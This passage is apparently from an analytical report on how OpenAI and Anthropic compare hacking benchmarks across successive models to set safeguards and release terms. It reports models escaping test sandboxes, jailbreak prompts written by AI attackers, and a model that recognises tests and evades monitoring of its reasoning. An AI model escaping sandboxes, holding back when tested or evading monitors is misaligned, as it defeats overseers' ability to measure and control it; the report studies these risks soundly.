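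The word "negligible" is the best argument against the lenient reading. If the margin of error must be negligible, a suite with a 14-point margin cannot support the claim. But a one-point margin would require about 7,700 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the code's reference to lightweight benchmarks.

The requirement that *all* scores be no higher needs some tolerance, because if two equal models took five large, independent suites, the new model would score no higher on all five only about 3% of the time. But under the lenient rule, a model with a true gain of five points on each of five suites the size of Cybench would still pass all five 57% of the time.

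The provision for minor gains allows a developer to apply the non-inferiority test with a margin justified as too small to raise the risk materially. This is consistent with both the tolerance for small gains and the safety margin, although the test needs about 500 tasks for a five-point margin. The code does not prescribe this calculation, so a regulator who receives a claim of "similarly safe" should ask which rule the developer used.

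The conditions that do not depend on benchmarks also give some protection against a weak test. For example, if experts had seen the new model break out of a sandbox that always held the reference model, equal benchmark scores would not satisfy the conditions. This protection works only if somebody has looked for such differences, and a developer that relies on lightweight tests is less likely to find them.

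### California's law on new and modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in that report and publish a framework describing how they assess and manage those risks. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it planned to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

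A developer must publish a report for a new model even if the model is worse at hacking than its predecessor. Comparison with the earlier model matters only for modified versions, which need a report if the modification is substantial. The largest developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether it is, and the law sets no threshold in points or computation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the release of an updated model as a possible reason for lighter testing. It also lists further training that materially changes a model's capabilities as a reason to update the model's report under the EU rules, but it gives no numerical test for a material change, which leaves a lot of discretion. A developer could judge this by the upper limit of the estimated gain, as in the trigger for a full assessment suggested earlier. An update it had tested too little would then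 count as material until it had better evidence.

SB 53 is mainly about disclosure, so a high hacking score does not by itself prevent a release. The law also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's governance framework follows the law and covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $5 billion cyberattack would therefore count only under the governance framework, even though both documents describe their highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words. Evaluators who judge a gain to be immaterial should state which definition of harm they used.

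### Buffers below a threshold

A developer that waits until a test shows a model at the threshold may act too late. The test may have underestimated the model, or the next model may cross the threshold before anyone tests again. A safety buffer deals with both problems by triggering action at a lower level of capability.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes such a buffer. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches the critical capability level for cyber when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm. The company's tests have alert thresholds below that level, so a model should trigger an alert before reaching it. An alert leads to a closer assessment but does not mean that the model has reached the critical level.

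In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test after each fourfold increase in effective compute and to set its warning level at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous. With this buffer, a model just below the warning level could be scaled up fourfold before the next test and still have a 1.5-fold margin for error.

The sixfold buffer was hard to use in practice. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it did not design its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities with enough confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect the results.

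The calculation is easier with time horizons. In an August 2025 version of its example framework, METR defined a dangerous level as the ability to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The strongest models have since passed that level on AISI's tasks, but it still serves as an illustration. Suppose that the true horizon may be up to twice the estimate. The alert level is then

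8 hours ÷ (2 × expected growth before the next test)

| Time until next test | Alert level if horizons double every 8 months | Alert level if they double every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 3.3 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 6 months | 2.4 hours | 1.7 hours |

The doubling times are the two AISI estimates discussed earlier. With the shorter one, a developer that tests every six months should act when it measures a horizon of 1.7 hours, about a fifth of the dangerous level.

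A wide buffer also causes false alarms. If the estimate of 1.7 hours were exactly right, the alert would come almost 11 months before models on the trend reached eight hours. Testing every nine weeks would cut this to just under seven months. If more precise tests showed that the true horizon could be at most 1.4 times the estimate, the nine-week alert level would rise from 2.9 to 4.2 hours. Paying for extra tasks therefore gives the developer more time to release models without additional restrictions.

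None of these buffers would reliably cover a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. If such a model's predecessor had a horizon of 2.9 hours, nine weeks of normal growth plus a seven-month lead would give the new model a horizon of about 11 hours. A buffer based on past trends therefore doesn't justify skipping the next model's test.

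### When a relative rule is good enough

The main argument for relative rules is that experts' time is scarce. Automated tests on two models can take days and cost a few thousand dollars, while a full assessment may involve outside specialists who attack real systems with the model's help. When Anthropic required comprehensive assessments every three months, it found that its teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods, so it changed the interval to six months. OpenAI relies on automated tests for frequent releases and uses deeper studies to check those tests. If a new model differs from an assessed one only in speed or writing style, the developer would learn little from repeating the whole assessment.

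Relative rules are also more practical when nobody can define the dangerous level precisely. Two evaluators who disagree about what counts as a hardened target may still agree that one model breaks into more of them than another.

The most serious objection to a relative rule is that it repeats any mistake in the original assessment. Suppose evaluators concluded that the reference model could not build working browser exploits, but only because they had given it a poor scaffold. A successor with the same ability would pass a relative test, as would the one after it, and even measuring the difference perfectly would not expose the error. Relative rules also miss improvements in scaffolds and, unless the reference stays fixed, the accumulation of small gains.

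OpenAI and Anthropic both set conditions that make it harder to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to competitors' models. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when an argument based on competitors' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

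Relative rules work best for deciding how much testing a new model needs, while absolute rules are better for deciding which safeguards it needs. A developer should have to run a full assessment when the reference assessment reaches a set age, when someone finds a much better scaffold, or when the new model does something dangerous that the reference model never did.

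## How comparisons have been used in release decisions

Between December 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about several releases to show how comparisons with earlier models affect their decisions. A developer needs better evidence to justify lighter safeguards or less testing than to justify adding safeguards, because a mistake could help attackers, whereas adding safeguards by mistake mostly causes delay and inconvenience.

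### OpenAI: from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2-Codex

In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's CTFs. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised in programming, solved 76%. OpenAI responded by planning as if each new model could reach High, the level at which its policy requires safeguards before release. But in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), dated 18 December, OpenAI judged its next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stronger than its predecessors but still below High.

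A 49-point rise is easily large enough to justify planning ahead, since the margin of error would be about 19 points even if the suite had only 40 tasks. The rise is weaker evidence of how reliably the models succeed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each CTF and counted it as solved if any of the "best set" of 12 attempts succeeded. Taken literally, this means one success in 16 attempts would be enough. If the earlier scores also allowed 12 attempts and all tasks were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have risen from about 3% to 11%.

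OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it did not perform consistently enough. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack and consistent performance. It used CTFs to test exploitation, simulated networks to test automation, and CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, to test consistency.

On the simulated networks, GPT-5.2-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general-purpose model of the same generation, did worse than both.

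| Scenario | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Capital | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| HTTPS Oracle | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Leaked Token | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Medium Command and Control | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Seven others | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Total | 9 of 11 (82%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

The two Codex models differed on only three scenarios. One model passed two of them and the other passed one, which is no evidence that either was better. A model passed a scenario if any of its 16 attempts succeeded. If two models each had a 10% chance of success per attempt, one would pass and the other fail about 30% of the time through luck alone. GPT-5.2-Codex also solved Leaked Token by a route the designers had not intended, and without that success it would have tied with GPT-5.2 Thinking. A pass could mean anywhere from one to 16 successes,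 so these results do not measure how consistently a model succeeded.

CVE-Bench was better suited to that purpose because OpenAI averaged three attempts per task. But OpenAI ran only 34 tasks. If a new model's gain is partly general and partly confined to a few tasks, as in the earlier mixed example, a test of this size would reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more. OpenAI described the improvement over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as incremental.

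The best evidence for the judgement that GPT-5.2-Codex was not yet High came from tests by Irregular that did not depend on comparison with an earlier model. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of attempts at exploitation and network attack tasks of medium and hard difficulty, and in 49% of attempts at evasion tasks. It solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, an attack with ten independent steps would succeed only 11% of the time. The judgement was therefore reasonable, but the comparison with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contributed little to it.

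A weakness of OpenAI's approach was that no test results would have required a High rating, because OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient. Its planning proved timely, as it deployed the first model that it treated as High in February 2026.

### OpenAI: from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The next threshold, Critical, came up that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
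|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI's system card rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release of GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI reached its conclusion only the night before the August announcement, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. Without waiting for firmer evidence, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and monitored all the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

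By September, both models had results on several suites. The FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench scores below come from Irregular, and the Sandbox Bench scores come from OpenAI. The noze.it article *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reproduces OpenAI's launch figures for the other three tests. The margins are rough estimates from the total scores, assuming one attempt per task and no correlation between the two models' results.

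| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 226 | 15% | 38% | +23 | 8 |
| ExploitGym | 869 | 30.3% | 42.4% | +12.1 | 4.5 |
| SRE-Bench, single attempt | 262 | 55.9% | 88.0% | +32.1 | 7 to 29 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 | 79.1% | 85.4% | +6.3 | 7.8 |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | 4.5% | 45.5% | +41 | 23 |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 | 27% | 59% | +32 | Needs results for each scenario |

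The margin for SRE-Bench is a range because its 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. The lower figure applies if every task is independent, and the higher one if each program counts as a single task. The gain on SEC-bench Pro is smaller than its margin, although a paired comparison would make it significant if the two models had different results on fewer than about 19% of the tasks. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and Sol solved six, a difference that could easily be luck (p is at least 0.25). The rise in the average success rate is more informative, but it still comes from only ten scenarios.

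Together, the results leave little doubt that Astra was much stronger than Sol, but they do not show that Astra was Critical, because that threshold is absolute. OpenAI based that rating mainly on its experts' tests of real software.

In these tests, OpenAI gave Astra the software's source code, web access, common research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents that work on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the browser build used in the test lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

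Results from one browser and one operating system are limited evidence for judging a threshold that refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular's tests broadened the evidence, since Astra found previously unknown flaws that Sol had not identified in a widely used database system and a phone. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it ran its browser test with the sandbox turned off. OpenAI may have succeeded where Irregular did not because it allowed more computing, or the two may have defined "hardened" differently.

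The Critical rating is therefore easier to defend as a precaution than as a measurement. If Astra was just below the threshold, the rating caused some unnecessary delay and blocked some legitimate work. Rating a Critical model as High would have weakened protection during development, when the model could do damage even without a malicious user.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the test results, because some of the caution about Astra was a response to what other models had done. OpenAI had already paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, which led the company to add monitoring.

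OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, but initially offered the model's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. It released a model with these abilities because it wanted defenders to be able to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. It acknowledged that the safeguards would at first hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately intended.

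The restriction works only if the model refuses harmful requests from everyone else. To support it, OpenAI also compared refusals in its cyber jailbreak tests, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. This probably overstates the improvement, because AI attackers had written some of the prompts to defeat earlier models. The gain over Sol also matters less for the release decision than the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, which the other safeguards have to catch.

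A critic could accept the Critical rating and still object to the release, because restricting who can use a model's hacking abilities does not prevent the model from misusing them itself. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra seemed "pretty misaligned", whereas OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model.

### Anthropic: arguments from a model already assessed

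In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, with public safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted. It then judged other models against that one. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 was well below Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A large gap between Sonnet 5 and the stronger Mythos 5 in offensive cyber capability is easy to detect. If the two models get different results on 20% of tasks, about 40 tasks are enough to detect a 20-point difference. But that gap alone does not justify safeguards like those of the older models, because Sonnet 5 could still be stronger than Opus 4.8.

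In the Windows tests described earlier, Opus 4.8 took full control through none of 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview through eight. A model that succeeded with three would be far below Mythos Preview, yet it could do something that Opus 4.8 could not. To justify giving Sonnet 5 the same safeguards as Opus 4.8, an evaluator should compare those two models directly and show that any gain by Sonnet 5 is below a margin set in advance.

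The finding about Opus 5 supports skipping a separate risk analysis between regular reports, because Anthropic's policy requires one only for significantly more capable models. However, the finding concerns overall capability, so Opus 5 may have been better at hacking and worse at other things. To compare hacking ability, the evaluator should use Mythos 5 as the reference instead of Fable 5, which has safeguards.

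Later results give some reassurance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The launch figures that noze.it reproduces include ExploitGym scores of 30.4% for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. If each model attempted each of the roughly 870 tasks once, the margin of error on that 8.4-point gap would be about four points. But Mythos 5.1 may itself have improved on Mythos 5, so a direct comparison would be needed to show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5.

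Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it found that the model met or exceeded the performance of Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. This decision needs less statistical support, since keeping strong safeguards is sensible whether the new model is equal or better. The size of the gain still matters for deciding how much wider the margin should be, because wider margins usually block more borderline requests, including legitimate ones from defenders.

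In the same system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a measured gain.

All three comparisons used the same underlying model as the reference, so small gains could not build up unnoticed from one comparison to the next. However, any mistake in the June assessment would carry over into all three.

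### The small steps of November 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. No gain in hacking ability could have moved either model to a higher level, because GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical and Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for hacking. The comparisons could still affect safeguards and access.

The evidence about the two models is of very different kinds.

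| Newer model | Test | Result compared with the earlier model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 20 recent browser flaws | 22 points higher | Exploit-writing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in the 11 it completed; median cost 61% lower | Attacking a whole network |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's tests of flaw discovery | Better | Finding flaws |
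| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's controlled sandbox tests | Fewer escapes | Mostly propensity |
| Mythos 5.2 | METR's assessment of an early version | Substantially better than Fable 5.1 | AI research with checkable results |

The gain of 22 points on browser flaws is large, but the set is small. If OpenAI still used 20 flaws, the gain exceeds its margin of error only if the differences between the models on individual flaws have a standard deviation below about 47 points. A gain spread fairly evenly over the flaws would meet this condition, but it might not be met if the newer model always solved a few flaws that the older one couldn't and did worse on others. Anyone with the 20 paired results can check this quickly.

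*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* appeared on 1 December, two weeks after the release. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as the control model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which confirmed that the network could separate a weaker model from stronger ones, but it could not separate the two Astra models by success rate.

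OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical and, according to Mowshowitz, applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, because safeguard tests had shown that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. That finding would have justified the change even if hacking ability had stayed the same.

Comparing only the two Astra models shows no change of level and misses a more important change in the cheaper, more widely used Sol line. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, the highest level, whereas it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in July. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the company's efficient model for everyday work.

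*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was better at discovering flaws but less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. These results are compatible because the second concerns the model's propensity to escape, not its ability to do so.

METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information Anthropic provided in a questionnaire and an interview. A similar gain in hacking would not be surprising, since hacking tasks also have checkable results, but METR was assessing AI research. It recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, using what it described as an early version of the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's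 summary before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic kept the same division between its two products in version 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic had recently expanded the verification programmes through which they apply. Both models are cheaper than version 5.1 and produce output up to 30% faster. Organisations that gain access to Mythos for the first time may see a much larger improvement than the step from 5.1 to 5.2.

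Mowshowitz asked what results would have triggered a higher threshold, and disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz expected GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating but questioned whether tests would remain informative. OpenAI had found more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being tested, and in some tests the model was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. If a newer model more often recognises a test and holds back, the measured gain will be too small. The results don't show that this happened in the hacking tests, but the risk grows as models get better at recognising tests.

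### What decided each case

One can judge how much a measured difference mattered by asking whether a somewhat higher score for the new model would have changed the decision.

| Decision | Main basis | Would a somewhat higher score have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex stays below High | Expert judgement about consistency | Probably not, since OpenAI did not consider high scores sufficient |
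| OpenAI adds controls for Astra in August | Precaution after early results | No |
| GPT-6 Astra is Critical | Expert tests on real software | No |
| Sonnet 5 gets older models' safeguards | Measured gap below Mythos 5 | Only if it had brought Sonnet 5 closer to Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 | Comparison across many abilities | Possibly, if the two were close |
| Fable 5.1 gets a wider safety margin | Comparison with Mythos 5, and precaution | It might have led to a still wider margin |
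| GPT-6.2 Astra gets stronger safeguards | Precaution, and tests of the safeguards | No change of level was possible |
| Mythos 5.2 stays restricted | Existing access rules | Unlikely |

Measured differences most influenced the decisions about Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the two decisions that allowed lighter safeguards or less analysis. Those decisions therefore needed the most careful statistics, including an equivalence margin and separate results for hacking. The comparison between Sol and Astra was the most thorough, but OpenAI could have reached the same decision from Astra's results alone.

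The thorough comparison was still useful. It showed a large jump on several independent suites, which made it less likely that the experts' successes were flukes or that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to promote its model. Developers may also need such comparisons to justify relaxing safeguards. A developer can add safeguards after every uncertain result for a while, but if each release blocks more legitimate work, pressure to relax the safeguards will grow, and the developer can do so responsibly only if it can show which gains are small.

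### A checklist for reading a published comparison

A reader who has a system card or an outside test report can check the following points before relying on a claimed difference:

- Which versions did the evaluator test? OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. According to Epoch AI, some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing an earlier version of it.
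- Did both models take the same tasks at about the same time, with the same scoring rule?
- How many tasks and attempts were there, and did one success in several attempts count as a pass?
- How much room did the predecessor's score leave for improvement?
- Did both models have the same tools, internet access and token budget, and were their safeguards on or off?
- What is the margin of error for the difference between the models, as opposed to the margin for each score?
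- Are results available for each task or at least for each skill, so that a new dangerous ability is not lost in an average?
- Who ran the test, and could the developer edit the report?
- What result would have led to a different decision, and did the developer say so beforehand?

The table applies some of these points to three of the comparisons above. "Missing" means the account of the test omits the information.

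| What a reader needs | GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated networks | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks for both models | Yes | Yes, on one snapshot | Yes |
| Number of tasks | 11 | 226 | 1 |
| Attempts per task | 16 | Missing | 12, one of them interrupted for GPT-6 Astra |
| Results for each task | Pass or fail only | Missing | Yes |
| Margin for the difference | Missing | Missing, but the totals are enough | The reader can calculate it for the success rate |
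| Room for improvement | Two scenarios | Plenty | None in the success rate |
| Safeguards on or off | Missing | Missing | Off |

Irregular's article does not list which FrontierCyber challenges each model solved, but there would be a gain however the individual results were arranged. Even in the worst case, where the two models solved completely different challenges, the gain would be 23 points with a margin of nine.

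For the simulated networks, by contrast, OpenAI published a result for every scenario, but only as a pass or a fail, even though its decision depended on how consistently the model succeeded. The number of successes out of 16 attempts would have shown whether GPT-5.2-Codex solved a scenario nearly every time or only once, and OpenAI must have had those numbers to decide which scenarios were passes.
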